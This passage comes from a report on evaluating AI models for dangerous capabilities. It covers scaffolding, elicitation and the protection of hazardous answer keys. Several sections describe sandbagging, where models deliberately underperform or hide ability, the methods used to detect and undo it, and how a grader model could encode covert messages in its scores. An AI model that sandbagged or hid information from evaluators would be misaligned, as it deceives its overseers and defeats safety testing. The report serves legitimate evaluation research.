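Those two scaffolds differed in many ways at once. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) made a more controlled comparison of three scaffolds on five models. GAIA is a set of general-assistant tasks involving web browsing, reading files and several steps of reasoning. The baseline scaffold was ReAct, in which the model alternates between thinking and acting. The second had the model write a plan and then carry it out. The third split the work into three roles: a planner, an actor that used the tools, and a rater that reviewed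 progress.

On the harder questions, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 56% with ReAct and 84% with the three roles. These scores exclude runs that failed because of a software fault, and counting those runs as wrong answers halves the gap to 14 points. ReAct had a different web tool and no text editor, so the tools may explain part of the difference. Starace ran every model with its reasoning mode off, which makes the results less representative of how people use these models.

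Starace had predicted that the choice of scaffold would matter less for stronger models. The table gives the gap between the best and worst scaffold for Anthropic's three models, again without the faulty runs.

| Model, from weakest to strongest | Easier questions | Harder questions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 25 points | 26 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 13 points | 22 points |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 3 points | 28 points |

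The prediction held on the easier questions and failed on the harder ones, which are closer to what a dangerous-capability evaluation has to measure. The pattern also varied between companies. GPT-5.5's gap on the harder questions was only 6 points.

An evaluator also can't find the best scaffold once and reuse it for every model. On the easier questions, the plan-then-execute scaffold scored 84.9% with GPT-5.5 but 22.6% with Haiku, which did far better with either of the other scaffolds. Good elicitation isn't always more expensive, though. On the harder questions, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview with the plan-then-execute scaffold was both the most accurate combination, at 86%, and the cheapest, at $0.23 per correct answer. Starace recommends running at least one alternative scaffold, which is an inexpensive way to check whether a score depends heavily on the scaffold. A program can run this check,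 which requires no knowledge of the questions' subject matter.

A scaffold can also change the question a model receives. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) tested six models on benchmarks of bias, truthfulness, excessive refusal and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Averaged over models and benchmarks, ReAct and a multi-agent scaffold each changed scores by less than a point. A third scaffold, which split each question among several workers and combined their answers, lowered scores by 7.3 points. The component that split the questions usually dropped the multiple-choice options before the workers saw them.

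These benchmarks measure behaviour rather than ability, but a component that divides up a biology or cyber task could lose information in the same way. The average also hid large differences between models. On the sycophancy questions, the same scaffold lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8.

### Strong models that build scaffolds for weaker ones

An AI model can write the scaffold. In *AI4AI at Test-Time*, Qian, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested this by having a "builder" model design a scaffold for a fixed target model. The builder worked in an ordinary coding tool such as Claude Code. It received the rules, an example of how to call the target, and 195 questions with their answers. It wrote a scaffold, ran it on those questions, looked at the mistakes and revised it, usually about five times. A person then ran the finished scaffold on a test of 3,900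 questions, of which the builder had seen at most 195.

The questions came from four benchmarks of theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people believe and want. A typical question is whether somebody knows that an object has moved, which depends on whether they saw it move. The main target was GPT-5.4-mini, which averaged 0.488 across the four benchmarks without a scaffold. The table shows its average with scaffolds from different builders.

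| Builder | GPT-5.4-mini's average score |
|---|---|
| No scaffold | 0.488 |
| Grok-0.1 | 0.563 |
| GPT-5.4-mini itself | 0.681 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, low effort | 0.711 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, medium effort | 0.793 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, high effort | 0.807 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, extra-high effort | 0.856 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.875 |
| Human-designed scaffold | 0.939 |

The study's headline result, a rise from 0.49 to 0.91, comes from the best single run, by GPT-5.5. The average over all 57 runs was 0.763. Every run beat the bare target model, and many also beat the 0.619 scored by the bare GPT-5.4, a larger model in the same family as the target.

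More reasoning by the builder helped, with Opus gaining 14.5 points between its lowest and highest effort. The number of times a builder tested its scaffold on the validation questions had almost no relation to the final score. A search program that blindly tries variants would therefore be a poor substitute for a builder that works out why the target fails. Choosing among several scaffolds is easy, because the best validation score had a correlation of 0.96 with the final score.

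A builder can be of some use even if it is no stronger than the target. GPT-5.4-mini improved its own score by 17 to 22 points, depending on the coding tool. It scored 0.981 on BigToM, the benchmark with the most regular questions, but on the benchmark with the least regular questions it did hardly better than with no scaffold.

Much of the improvement came from code that answered the questions. If the answer always depends on whether a person saw the object move, a program can search for a sentence saying so and choose the answer without calling the target. Among the 18 runs for which Qian and colleagues measured this, those that answered more questions by code or fixed rules generally scored higher, with a correlation of 0.72. The builders' strength may explain part of this correlation, since the strongest builders also wrote most of the heavily coded scaffolds.

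In the best run, code or rules answered 86% of the questions, which left only about 550 of the 3,900 for GPT-5.4-mini. In one of Opus's runs, they answered practically all of the questions and the scaffold scored 0.879, so that score is almost no evidence of what GPT-5.4-mini can do. Qian and colleagues interpret the gains mainly as ability that the target already had but did not reliably use. This may be true of the scaffolds that gave the target a clearer prompt and a strict answer format, but it can't be true of questions that the code answered alone.

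*"LLM Agent Performance" Is Not a Single Evaluation Target* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes scores that describe a model inside a fixed scaffold from scores that describe the whole system of model and scaffold. Both matter for dangerous capabilities. A system that can carry out an attack is dangerous whichever part supplies the ability, but a developer deciding whether to release GPT-5.4-mini needs to know what that model adds. An evaluator could check by running the same scaffold with a much weaker model in its place. If the score hardly changes, most of the performance comes from the scaffold.

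A strong builder can thus put its own knowledge of the subject into the scaffold. For a biological-weapons test, it might write the hard parts of the plan into the code or the prompts, and the evaluator would then be measuring the builder's knowledge instead of the target's. A builder that knows little biology can't do this, which is an argument for using a narrow one. But such a builder may also fail to understand the target's mistakes.

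The gains were smaller for strong targets, which interest evaluators more. Gemini 3.5 Flash averaged 0.761 without a scaffold and 0.871 with one, and almost all of the increase came from BigToM. Each of the five builders' scaffolds lowered its score on at least one benchmark, in nine of twenty cases overall. On one benchmark its average fell from 0.82 to 0.77. An evaluator can guard against this by always testing the model without a scaffold too and keeping the higher score. Gemini 3.5 Flash built its own best scaffold, which scored 0.939, so a target may be able to do much of its own elicitation if it cooperates.

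Theory-of-mind questions are well suited to automatic scaffolds because their answers are short and definite, and at least one of the benchmarks generates its questions from templates, which makes the patterns easy to turn into code. The scaffolds still did worst on the questions that were hardest to reduce to rules, such as inferring a person's goal from ambiguous actions. Debugging a laboratory protocol or chaining several software flaws into an attack is probably more like those questions than like the ones in BigToM.

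### Small models trained to direct larger ones

Some developers train a small model to improve the performance of larger ones. In *Weak-for-Strong* (2025), a weak "meta-agent" writes a workflow for a stronger model as a Python program, runs it and uses the score to write a better one. Reinforcement learning then trains the meta-agent by rewarding it for workflows that score well, while the stronger model stays unchanged.

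*ToolOrchestra* (2025) trains a model with 8 billion parameters to choose among tools and other models, some of them more capable than itself, over many steps. The paper hypothesizes that a small model is enough for this if it learns to coordinate the others well. Another language model writes a description of each larger model from its attempts at ten training tasks, so the small model doesn't have to discover what each one is good at.

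*COLLATOR* (2026) trains a 7-billion-parameter model to assign work to three others, with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters. For each task, the model writes several candidate plans, and the training procedure runs the valid ones and compares their rewards. Suppose four plans earn 20, 40, 40 and 60 points. The average is 40, so training makes the 60-point plan more likely and the 20-point plan less likely. The procedure needs the scores but no explanation of why one plan was better.

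These systems come closest to a purpose-built narrow elicitor, because their director needs skill at managing other models and can leave knowledge of the subject to them. But in *COLLATOR* the largest worker is less than five times the director's size, and all the models are from the Qwen2.5 family. The gap between a small open model and a frontier model is far wider, and a workflow that suits a 32-billion-parameter model may not suit the frontier model. Starace's results with Haiku and GPT-5.5 point to this risk.

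The director also learns from graded tasks. *COLLATOR* uses up to 480 training examples per dataset. An evaluator could easily collect that many harmless coding problems, but a collection of 480 graded bioweapons tasks would itself be hazardous. It would be safer to train the director on harmless tasks and hope that its skill carries over to dangerous ones.

*ToolOrchestra* and *COLLATOR* also differ from an evaluation in purpose. They try to solve the task with any combination of models, so they may send a step to whichever model does it best or most cheaply, while an evaluator wants to find the most that one particular model can do. *Weak-for-Strong* is closer to an evaluation because it builds the workflow around a single strong model. However, its workflows are also programs and could take over part of the reasoning, as Qian's scaffolds did.

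### When the target hides its ability

Scaffolds and prompts help a model that is trying to do well. A better prompt may not help when a model is sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming on the test, because the model may already have everything the prompt provides.

Researchers study this question with "password-locked" models. They train a model to give poor answers unless the prompt contains a password. They measure the model's true ability by including the password, then leave it out and test how much of that ability an elicitation method recovers.

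*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest between two teams. The red team prepared five versions of Llama 3.3 70B, two that were sandbagging and three that were honest. The honest ones could have odd habits, such as switching languages, to mislead the blue team, which had to identify the sandbagging models.

In the first phase, the blue team had 160 person-hours and could read transcripts, try prompts and examine the models' internal activity, but could not train the models. It classified one of the five models correctly, mislabelling all three honest models as sandbaggers and missing one of the two sandbaggers. Reading transcripts did not help much because the red team had trained the sandbaggers to imitate a real weaker model, so their mistakes looked natural.

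In the second phase, the blue team had 80 more person-hours and could fine-tune the models on up to 16 correct answers. Training on a single correct answer restored full performance in both sandbaggers. One answer can't teach a model much about the other questions, so a large jump in its score suggests that it could already answer them. But the models that weren't sandbagging sometimes improved too, and the blue team still classified only two of the five models correctly.

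If fine-tuning brings every model up to its full performance, an evaluator can measure capability by reporting the new scores, without working out which models were deliberately underperforming. Taylor and colleagues recommend this approach in the short term.

Restoring the sandbagging models' performance required a correct demonstration from the test itself, which for a hazardous subject means a hazardous answer. Training them on tasks where they were not sandbagging did not work, and neither did training them not to refuse. In the game, a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.1, supplied the demonstrations in place of human experts. For a new frontier model there may be no stronger model, in which case an expert would have to write the demonstrations. A simple program could then train the model on them.

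### Unlocking a model without hazardous answers

Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026), in *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*, found a method that needs no correct answers and leaves the weights alone. It edits the model's activations, the numbers that pass between its layers as it works. They record the activations when the model answers honestly and when it sandbags, and take the average difference as a direction, v, with length one. For an activation h, the edit is

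h → h − (h·v)v + t\*v

The product h·v measures how far h lies along the direction. The edit replaces that amount with t\*, the average value when the model is honest, and leaves everything unrelated to the direction unchanged.

In one small model, the value was −28 when the model was locked and +68 when it was unlocked. Performance stayed low until the edit raised the value to about +31, about 61% of the way from locked to unlocked, and then rose sharply. Deleting the direction often failed because that sets the value to 0, which is only 29% of the way.

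Le and colleagues measure the share of the gap between sandbagged and honest performance that their edit recovers. For example, a model that scores 20% when sandbagging, 90% when honest and 83% after the edit has recovered (83 − 20) / (90 − 20), or 90%, of the gap. Across eleven password-locked models, the average recovery was between 94% and 101%, about the same as with fine-tuning. Two to five pairs of honest and sandbagged examples were enough in the two models where they tried smaller samples.

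The most useful result for dividing up an evaluation is that the direction carried over between subjects. Le and colleagues found it with school science questions, then used it to recover hidden answers on WMDP, a multiple-choice test of knowledge related to weapons of mass destruction. The component that finds the direction would therefore not need any hazardous questions. It does need access to the model's internals, so an outside evaluator would need the developer's help unless the model's weights are public.

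The method also needs honest examples from the model, which the researchers could get because they had the password. They recovered about 90% of the gap on WMDP with a few password-unlocked examples from school science, but only about 28% with a reference that didn't use the password. A direction also worked only for the kind of sandbagging it came from. One taken from a model instructed to underperform recovered almost nothing from a password-locked model.

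Fine-tuning is less dependable than the auditing game might suggest. *Eliciting Sandbagged LLM Capability via Structural Interventions on Attention-Head Functional Networks* (Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues, 2026) compares several methods on two password-locked versions of the model Mistral. The paper's own method adjusts attention heads, the parts of a language model that carry information between words. It adjusts the heads whose links to related heads weaken most when a model sandbags.

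| Method | Accuracy, base version | Accuracy, instruction-tuned version |
|---|---|---|
| Adding random noise to the weights | 15.6% | 15.5% |
| Fine-tuning the whole model | 28.2% | 17.8% |
| Adjusting selected attention heads | 52.3% | 51.6% |
| Five worked examples in the prompt | 57.8% | 51.4% |

The fine-tuning demonstrations came from a test of general knowledge, but the makers of these models had locked them on WMDP. That may be why fine-tuning did so badly here, since Taylor and colleagues also found that training on other tasks did not work. Fine-tuning results also varied widely in a separate test, where Qwen3-32B had instructions to underperform. They averaged 63.6%, with a spread of about 19 points across five runs. Adjusting the heads reached 70.3%, with a spread of about one point.

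Putting five examples in the prompt requires no access to the model's internals, and it worked as well as any other method on the locked models. It also raised Qwen3-32B's score from about 27% to 73%, but it lowered the score of Mistral-24B, which was also told to sandbag, from about 24% to 16%. No method was best on every model, so an evaluator should run several and keep the highest score. The table shows what each method requires.

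| Method | Access to the model | Correct answers | Anything else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples in the prompt | Ordinary use | A few | – |
| Fine-tuning | Weights | One to 16, from the test itself | – |
| Reference-grafting | Internal activations | None | Honest examples from the same model |
| Adjusting attention heads | Internal activations | A few | Honest and sandbagged behaviour to compare |

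### Why chosen underperformance may be harder to undo

Training a password lock into a model installs a fairly simple switch. The model underperforms on any question that lacks the password, and the same internal change appears each time. One correct demonstration or one edit can be enough to flip the switch. Taylor and colleagues warn that models may be harder to unlock if they sandbag because of their own goals or because they reason their way to it during the test.

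Such a model might adapt by doing well on the kind of question it saw in training while still failing the others, or by recognising the elicitation as part of the test. It would also have no password, so the evaluator would have no sure way to get an honest example for comparison. But a model that has to reason about when to underperform may reveal this in its written reasoning. The red team's models were harder to catch this way because their training had built the behaviour in directly.

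Some evidence comes from a less artificial case, in which Le and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train models to underperform when the prompt suggested an evaluation. They varied the wording so that no single phrase triggered the behavior. One such model scored 85% normally and 4% when the prompt suggested a test, and their edit recovered 99% of the difference. But when they trained models to underperform while writing free text rather than choosing an answer, the edit failed in three of four usable runs.

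The edit also failed against circuit-breaking, a defence that scrambles a model's activations every time it processes hazardous text. A program that checked only which answer letter the model chose would have reported that the edit recovered 89% of the hidden ability in one published circuit-broken model. But when the model wrote freely, much of the text was incoherent, and the real recovery was about 35%.

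Most of these experiments used questions with short, definite answers. A model has many more ways to underperform when it writes a long plan. It can leave out a step or choose a slightly wrong quantity and still look competent, and the evaluator has to notice the error before eliciting a better plan.

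## Does dividing the work remove the dangerous knowledge or move it?

Dividing an evaluation mostly moves the dangerous knowledge out of the models and into files. A grader needs very little knowledge of biology if it has an answer key, but the key then has to contain the knowledge the grader lacks. The table shows what each component needs and whether a file can supply it.

| Component | What it must hold | Can a file supply it? |
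|---|---|---|
| Item writer | Source material and, for most items, the solution | Yes, if somebody has already written the solution down |
| Elicitor | A score for each attempt, and sometimes worked examples | Yes, but the examples may have to come from the test itself |
| Grader | The answer key or rubric | Yes, if good answers differ from the key in only a few ways |
| Store of results | The target model's answers and their scores | It is a file already, but nobody chooses its contents in advance |

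The grader's row has the best evidence. Lin's cheap graders were reliable only when they had the official answers, and *Where LLM Graders Succeed and Break* (2026) reports a similar result for computer-science exams. Without the reference solution, a small Gemini model went from marking 1.8 points too low on average to 3.3 points too high. Somebody therefore has to understand the subject well enough to write the answer key, but only once, and the evaluator then has to protect that file instead of an expert model.

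### What changes when the knowledge is in a file

An evaluator can encrypt a file, record who opens it and delete it after the test. Removing knowledge of a subject from a trained model is much harder. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) cites a series of studies in which a little further training defeated attempts to do so. A file also helps only with the questions it covers, whereas a capable model may be able to adapt a protocol to different equipment or work out why an experiment failed.

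However, a stolen answer key is easier to use than stolen model weights. Running a large model requires expensive hardware, but anyone who copies an answer key can read it. Bricman (2023) warns in *Hashmarks* that publishing bioterrorism questions with correct answers would amount to publishing an "FAQ" on the subject. Keeping the knowledge in a short key instead of a large model is probably still better, because a thief can learn only what the key contains.

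The stored results may include knowledge that the author of the answer key didn't have, because the target model wrote the answers. They can also accumulate quickly. In FUSE's harm test, twelve models each received 200 queries and complied with 77% to 100% of them, producing about 2,200 answers. The file also contains each answer's harm score, so a thief could sort the answers and read the most harmful first.

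Deleting the answers after grading would remove most of this risk. But then nobody could check the grades, measure the grader's error rates or find out later that the target had been refusing. An evaluator could keep a small sample of the answers under tight control and delete the rest, although this would make estimates of the error rates less precise.

### How evaluators protect the material

Jin and colleagues designed FUSE so that everything specific to a subject sits in one module, which contains attack scenarios, a bank of multiple-choice questions, open-ended harm queries and a rubric. The rest of the software runs the tests and adds up the scores, and it contains no chemistry or biology. The team can therefore share that part while protecting the module.

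The material is released in two tiers. The open tier contains the software, the documentation and prompt templates with the sensitive wording removed. The controlled tier, for vetted users, contains the scenarios, queries, question banks, full prompts, logs and raw answers. The harm queries came from public benchmarks, so restricting the answers probably improves safety more than restricting the questions. The AI companies' terms also forbid redistributing the raw answers.

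Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) sorts its chemical and biological tests by how closely they approach real weapons. Meta was deciding whether to release the weights of Code World Model (CWM), a 32-billion-parameter coding model. It used public tests, private tests of dual-use skills, and private "high risk" tests of laboratory work directly related to harmful agents or deliberate proxies for them. The table gives the accuracy of CWM and three other open models on one public and three private tests.

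| Model | WMDP-Bio (public) | Virology Capabilities Test (private, dual-use) | Human Pathogens Capabilities Test (private, high-risk) | BioProtocol Proxy (private, high-risk) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 86.4% | 27.3% | 39.4% | 46.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 86.3% | 40.7% | 48.1% | 50.3% |
| Qwen3-Coder | 83.2% | 25.7% | 33.2% | 51.0% |
| CWM | 78.1% | 23.8% | 31.2% | 43.6% |
| Human experts | – | 22.0% | 31.0% | – |

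CWM came last on all four tests, so the public test alone would have supported the same decision about it. But that test shows no difference between Llama 4 Maverick and gpt-oss-120b, which are 13 points apart on virology. The virology result has a margin of error of about 8 points for each model, and the two tests differ in format as well as subject. WMDP-Bio is also easy to game. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports that always choosing the longest of the four answers scores 46%. An evaluator who uses only public questions has no secrets to guard, but may be unable to tell strong models apart.

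Cyber evaluators can also protect their tasks by generating new versions from templates. Meta wrote 12 private templates for exploitation tasks, and a program can turn each into many versions with different memory layouts. A leaked solution to one version may not work on the next, so the evaluator can easily replace a compromised task. Writing a program that produces new laboratory problems with correct answers would be much harder.

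### A key that nobody can read

Bricman proposed a way to publish an evaluation without revealing its answers. The method uses a hash function, which turns any text into a fixed string that nobody can practically convert back into the text. Websites store passwords this way. The expert who writes a question hashes the correct answer together with the question and gives the evaluator only the result. To grade a response, a program hashes it in the same way and checks whether the two strings match. Neither the program nor anything else the evaluator holds contains a readable answer.

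The scheme also lets the organiser do some quality control without seeing the answers. Other experts answer the same questions and hash their answers, and the organiser discards any question on which the hashes differ. This would catch one expert's mistake, but not a mistake that all of them share.

The scheme's main limit is that changing one character of an answer produces a completely different string. "4.2 g" and "4,200 mg" would not match, and two laboratory protocols almost never would. The scheme therefore suits questions with one short, exact answer, such as the standard name of a chemical.

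The answer must also be hard to guess, because anyone can hash a list of candidates and look for a match. Bricman suggests a deliberately slow function that takes about a minute per guess on one processor core. Trying 10,000 chemical names would then take about a week on one core, but less than two hours on a hundred. If a language model could narrow the list to 20 names, trying them all would take 20 minutes on one core. Bricman replies that a model that can do this already has part of the knowledge, and that the aim is to make guessing take more effort than it is worth.

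### What a proxy loses

A proxy task keeps the most dangerous details out of the pipeline altogether. To make its two proxy tests, Meta had outside experts find less harmful organisms with properties similar to those of dangerous agents. For BioProtocol Proxy, the experts chose 15 such organisms and wrote 60 full-length protocols for working with them, which became 400 multiple-choice questions.

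The experts still needed to know the dangerous agents to choose good substitutes. Any record of which substitute stands for which agent is hazardous too, since a reader could use it to work out how to apply the protocols. Meta keeps both proxy tests in its most restricted tier, so it evidently doesn't consider a proxy safe to publish.

A proxy can also give the wrong score. The general science questions in FUSE, a very loose proxy, overstated what eleven of the twelve models knew about hazards. A closer proxy could give a score that is too high or too low. Ackerman and colleagues warned of the same problem with harmless substitutes for dangerous pathogens.

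In cybersecurity, proxy tasks usually leave out the defender. Meta notes that its hacking tasks don't reproduce a full company network, including identity systems, monitoring and staff who respond to intrusions. A model that breaks into an undefended machine may fail against a company that notices the attempt. Meta also gave the models only basic tools, which may have lowered their scores.

Meta could tolerate such errors because it was only comparing models. It concluded that releasing CWM would add little risk because CWM generally did no better than other open models. An evaluator checking whether a new frontier model is the first to cross a threshold has no comparable model to measure it against.

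### Can a model without the knowledge still work with it?

If the answer key contains the expertise, the safest grader might be a model that has never learned the subject. Developers can try to make one by filtering the training data. O'Brien and colleagues trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters after removing documents on hazardous biology, about 8% of the main training set. The filtered models did much worse on questions about biological threats and no worse on unrelated subjects. They were also hard to teach the missing material, even with 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens of relevant text.

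The filtered models could still use such material when it was in the prompt. The team wrote 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers, meant to be hard for a non-expert without the abstract and trivial with it. Both the filtered models and the unfiltered one did well when given the abstract. This is close to what a grader does when it compares a short answer with a key, so a filtered model could probably do that job.

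Adding circuit-breaking, the scrambling defence mentioned earlier, could make a filtered model useless as a grader. When the team combined the two, the models had trouble answering even when given the abstract. An evaluator would have to leave circuit-breaking off and control access to the model instead.

Recognising a hazardous subject is easier than judging an answer about it. Rathi and Radford removed medical text from the training data of models with up to 1.8 billion parameters, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. A simple classifier applied to the filtered models' internal activity could tell medical text from other text almost as well as with an unfiltered model, but it did poorly at telling neurology from infectious disease. Rathi and Radford think the filtered models were mainly separating familiar from unfamiliar text.

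A filtered model could therefore help pick out hazardous answers for restricted storage. Grading without a key requires much finer distinctions, because a correct protocol and one with a fatal mistake belong to the same subject and may share nearly every word. Neither of these experiments involved grading, so we still don't know how well a filtered model would grade a long plan, even with a key.

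Filtering may also make refusals less precise. *Mark, Don't Erase* (2026) reports that models refuse more precisely the more of the hazardous subject they retain, and its method marks hazardous sentences in the training data instead of deleting them. Rathi and Radford found that one form of filtering made it easier to train refusals, but their models only had to refuse medical questions and answer everything else. Separating dangerous biology questions from harmless ones is harder and probably takes some knowledge of biology. An item writer needs this ability because it has to detect when a question has become too dangerous to write down.

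### A specialist, or a general model with a file

An evaluator could train a specialist model on the hazardous material or give the same material to a general model during the test. The specialist may be worse at planning and using tools, which would make it less dangerous on its own. But it retains the knowledge permanently and can apply it to questions that nobody anticipated, and training it requires a large hazardous dataset. A general model loses access to the material when the session ends, although it may already contain a good deal of biological knowledge and be able to act on it.

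A filtered model with a file has little hazardous knowledge before or after the session, so it avoids the main drawback of the other two options. It looks like the safest of the three for grading short answers with a clear key. However, a small filtered model may be too weak to grade long plans, like the weakest graders in RAND's tests.

Making a filtered model also requires hazardous material. O'Brien and colleagues built their list of forbidden terms from 24,453 documents on the subject, and experts labelled examples for their classifier. The developer therefore needs the dangerous knowledge to build a grader that lacks it.

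Filtering may work less well for specialist biology models, which learn from biological sequences instead of ordinary text. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025) reports recovering harmful capabilities from Evo 2, a model trained on genomes, even though its developers had filtered the training data. Some of the relevant information was present in the model's internal activity without any further training. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) treats it as an open question whether the good results from language models carry over.

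The same paper describes an alternative in which developers confine the dual-use knowledge to a small group of the model's parameters during training, so that they can remove those parameters later. This produces one model with the knowledge, for trusted users, and one without it. An evaluator could use the limited version for most jobs and the full one only when an item needs it. But nobody has yet tested how well this safeguard resists tampering in biological models.

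### Putting the pieces back together

Several limited models may be able to do together what none of them can do alone. *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, 2024) argued that testing models one at a time misses this danger. *Divide, Consult, Conquer* (Russinovich, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) found that two models together completed some harmful tasks that neither completed alone. An evaluation pipeline is also a combination of models, and CVE-Factory's developers divided the work because one agent could not manage it.

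The evaluator has an advantage over someone trying to prevent misuse of public models, because the evaluator decides what passes between the components. The evaluator can separate access so that no person, model or account can reach the items, the answer keys and the results together. This is an established practice for people, and the AI Security Institute already does it with its staff. But there seems to be no published test of whether it works when the components are capable models, which may infer what they have not received.

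Another reply is to restrict the interface so that each component can send only one kind of message. FUSE's grader gives four scores from 0 to 25. If these are whole numbers, each grading has 26⁴ (about 457,000) possible results and can carry about 19 bits of information, equivalent to two or three typed characters. Together, 2,200 gradings could carry about 5 kilobytes. A grader that deliberately encoded a message in those scores could send a page or two of text, but the recipient would have to know the code.

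FUSE's interface lets more information through than this, because its grader writes text under fixed headings and a program then extracts the scores. To get the benefit, an evaluator would have to keep only the scores and discard the text, including the grader's reasons. Jin and colleagues also ran a small cyber pilot on three models to test whether their module design could move to a second subject. The pilot did not test whether information could leak through the design.

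A person could also hold the answer keys and release them only for an approved run. O'Brien and colleagues suggest a similar control for models that a company keeps on its own servers. The company would connect a filtered model to a database of dual-use knowledge only for trusted users. In their experiment, the filtered models could use the text they received, but the experiment did not test the access control. One approval may cover thousands of gradings, so the person can't check how the pipeline uses the key each time.

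None of these measures limits the target model, which the evaluator has to run anyway. A highly capable target may be more dangerous than all the files combined. If the target is weak, the answer keys may be the most hazardous thing the evaluator has, and they will still need guarding after the evaluator judges the target safe.

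## Do scores on separate steps show what a model can do across a whole task?

Most of the tests described so far measure one skill at a time, such as designing DNA fragments or exploiting a single software flaw. To cause harm, an attacker has to complete every step and use the result of each in the next. A low score on a necessary step is good evidence that a model would fail at the whole task, but high scores on every step are much weaker evidence that it would succeed.

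### The arithmetic of chained steps

If every step is necessary, a model's chance of completing the whole task can't be higher than its chance of completing its worst step. This is the main argument for testing the parts and combining the results, as Liu and colleagues recommend.

Suppose the steps are also independent, so that success at one doesn't change the chance of success at another. The chance of completing all of them is then the product of the separate chances:

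P = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

The table applies this to two models that face the same ten steps.

| Chance of success at each step | Average | Whole task, no retries | Whole task, one retry after each failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 at all ten | 0.90 | 0.35 | 0.90 |
| 0.99 at nine, 0.20 at one | 0.91 | 0.18 | 0.36 |

The second model has the higher average but about half the chance of finishing. An evaluator who reports only the average would rank the two models in the wrong order.

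One retry raises the chance of passing a 0.90 step to 1 − 0.10², or 0.99, and the chance of passing ten such steps in a row to 0.90. The second model gains less because a retry raises its chance at the weak step only from 0.20 to 0.36. It would need eleven attempts to raise its chance of passing that step above 0.90.

These figures assume that the model detects every failure. If the first model detects only half of its failures, its chance of completing each step is 0.90 + 0.10 × 0.5 × 0.90, or 0.945, and its chance of finishing the task is 0.57. The result therefore depends heavily on error detection, which a test that scores each step once doesn't measure.

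The steps may not be independent either. Ten scores of 0.90 could come from a model that never finishes, if every attempt fails at exactly one step, or from one that finishes 90% of the time, if all its failures fall on the same attempts. The second model, with nine high scores and one of 0.20, must finish between 11% and 20% of the time, so an evaluator learns more from its low score than from the nine high ones.

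For example, AISI tests the skills an AI system would need to escape human control, and reports that success rates on its self-replication tests rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025. If escape requires self-replication, the 5% rate was good evidence that models could not escape, but the 60% rate doesn't establish that they now can.

The argument against adding up step scores is that a whole task requires skills that the separate steps don't test. The model has to plan its approach, keep track of what it has done, recover from mistakes and pass usable results from one step to the next. Suppose a model succeeds at each of ten steps 99% of the time but makes each of the nine connections between them only 90% of the time. Its chance of finishing the task is 0.99¹⁰ × 0.90⁹, or about 0.35.

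ABC-Bench leaves out one of these connections. Its robot task begins with DNA fragments already in the wells, so the agent never has to assemble fragments it designed. A mistake that passed the checks on the design task but ruined the assembly would not affect either score.

Its scores also include partial credit, so the product of Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview's 0.94, 0.78 and 1.00, which is 0.73, isn't the model's chance of completing all three steps. A model that always met three of four essential criteria would score 0.75 on a step but never produce a working result. To combine the steps, an evaluator needs the share of attempts at each step that worked completely.

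### The 32-step network

Cybersecurity offers the best evidence because evaluators can run the whole attack in a simulation. AISI built a network called The Last Ones, with about 20 machines in four sections. The attack has 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours. The table gives results for runs of up to 100 million tokens each.

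| Model | Average steps completed | Complete runs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 16 | 0 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, first version tested | 22 | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | about 22 | 3 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, later version | – | 6 of 10 |

The first version of Mythos Preview, which AISI reported on in April 2026, was the first model to complete the attack. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports the later results for complete runs, and The Decoder reports GPT-5.5's average.

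Opus 4.6 completed an average of 16 of the 32 steps but never finished the task, so its average doesn't mean it succeeds half the time. The average is still useful for comparing models before any of them can finish. It let AISI see progress among models that would all have scored zero on a count of complete runs.

The complete runs also show how reliable each step has to be. If all 32 steps were independent and equally hard, a model would need a 96.3% chance of completing each one to finish the whole attack 30% of the time, and a 98.4% chance to finish it 60% of the time. A difference of about two points on the separate steps would therefore double the number of complete attacks.

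The real steps were evidently not equally hard. Mythos Preview's three complete runs account for 96 of its roughly 220 steps, so its seven failed runs averaged about 18. If the steps had been equally hard, the failed runs would have averaged only about 12. The model seems to have completed the early part of the attack fairly reliably and had more difficulty later.

Ten runs are too few for a precise estimate. Three successes in ten are consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%, and six with a rate from about 26% to 88%. The two versions of Mythos Preview may differ less than their results suggest.

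AISI also has a suite of narrow cyber tasks, each testing a skill such as taking apart a program or exploiting a website. AISI estimates that the six longest would take experts at least eight hours. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt with a budget of 2.5 million tokens. The later version failed in four out of ten runs on the network, even with a budget 40 times as large. The network is longer than any of the narrow tasks, so the gap may be partly due to length rather than to the connections between steps.

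A comparison between two models gives more direct evidence. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, performed about as well as Opus 4.6 on the narrow tasks at all four levels of difficulty. On the network, it followed Opus 4.6's path to step 11 and then stalled, getting only about as far overall as the older Opus 4.5. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* treats the network result as weaker evidence because it comes from a small set of simulations. But the result is what you would expect if the two models had similar skills and GLM-5.2 was worse at combining them.

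AISI points out that a model that stalls may either lack the skill for the next step or be unable to keep planning and acting over such a long task. The record of how far it got doesn't show which explanation is right.

### Running out of tokens

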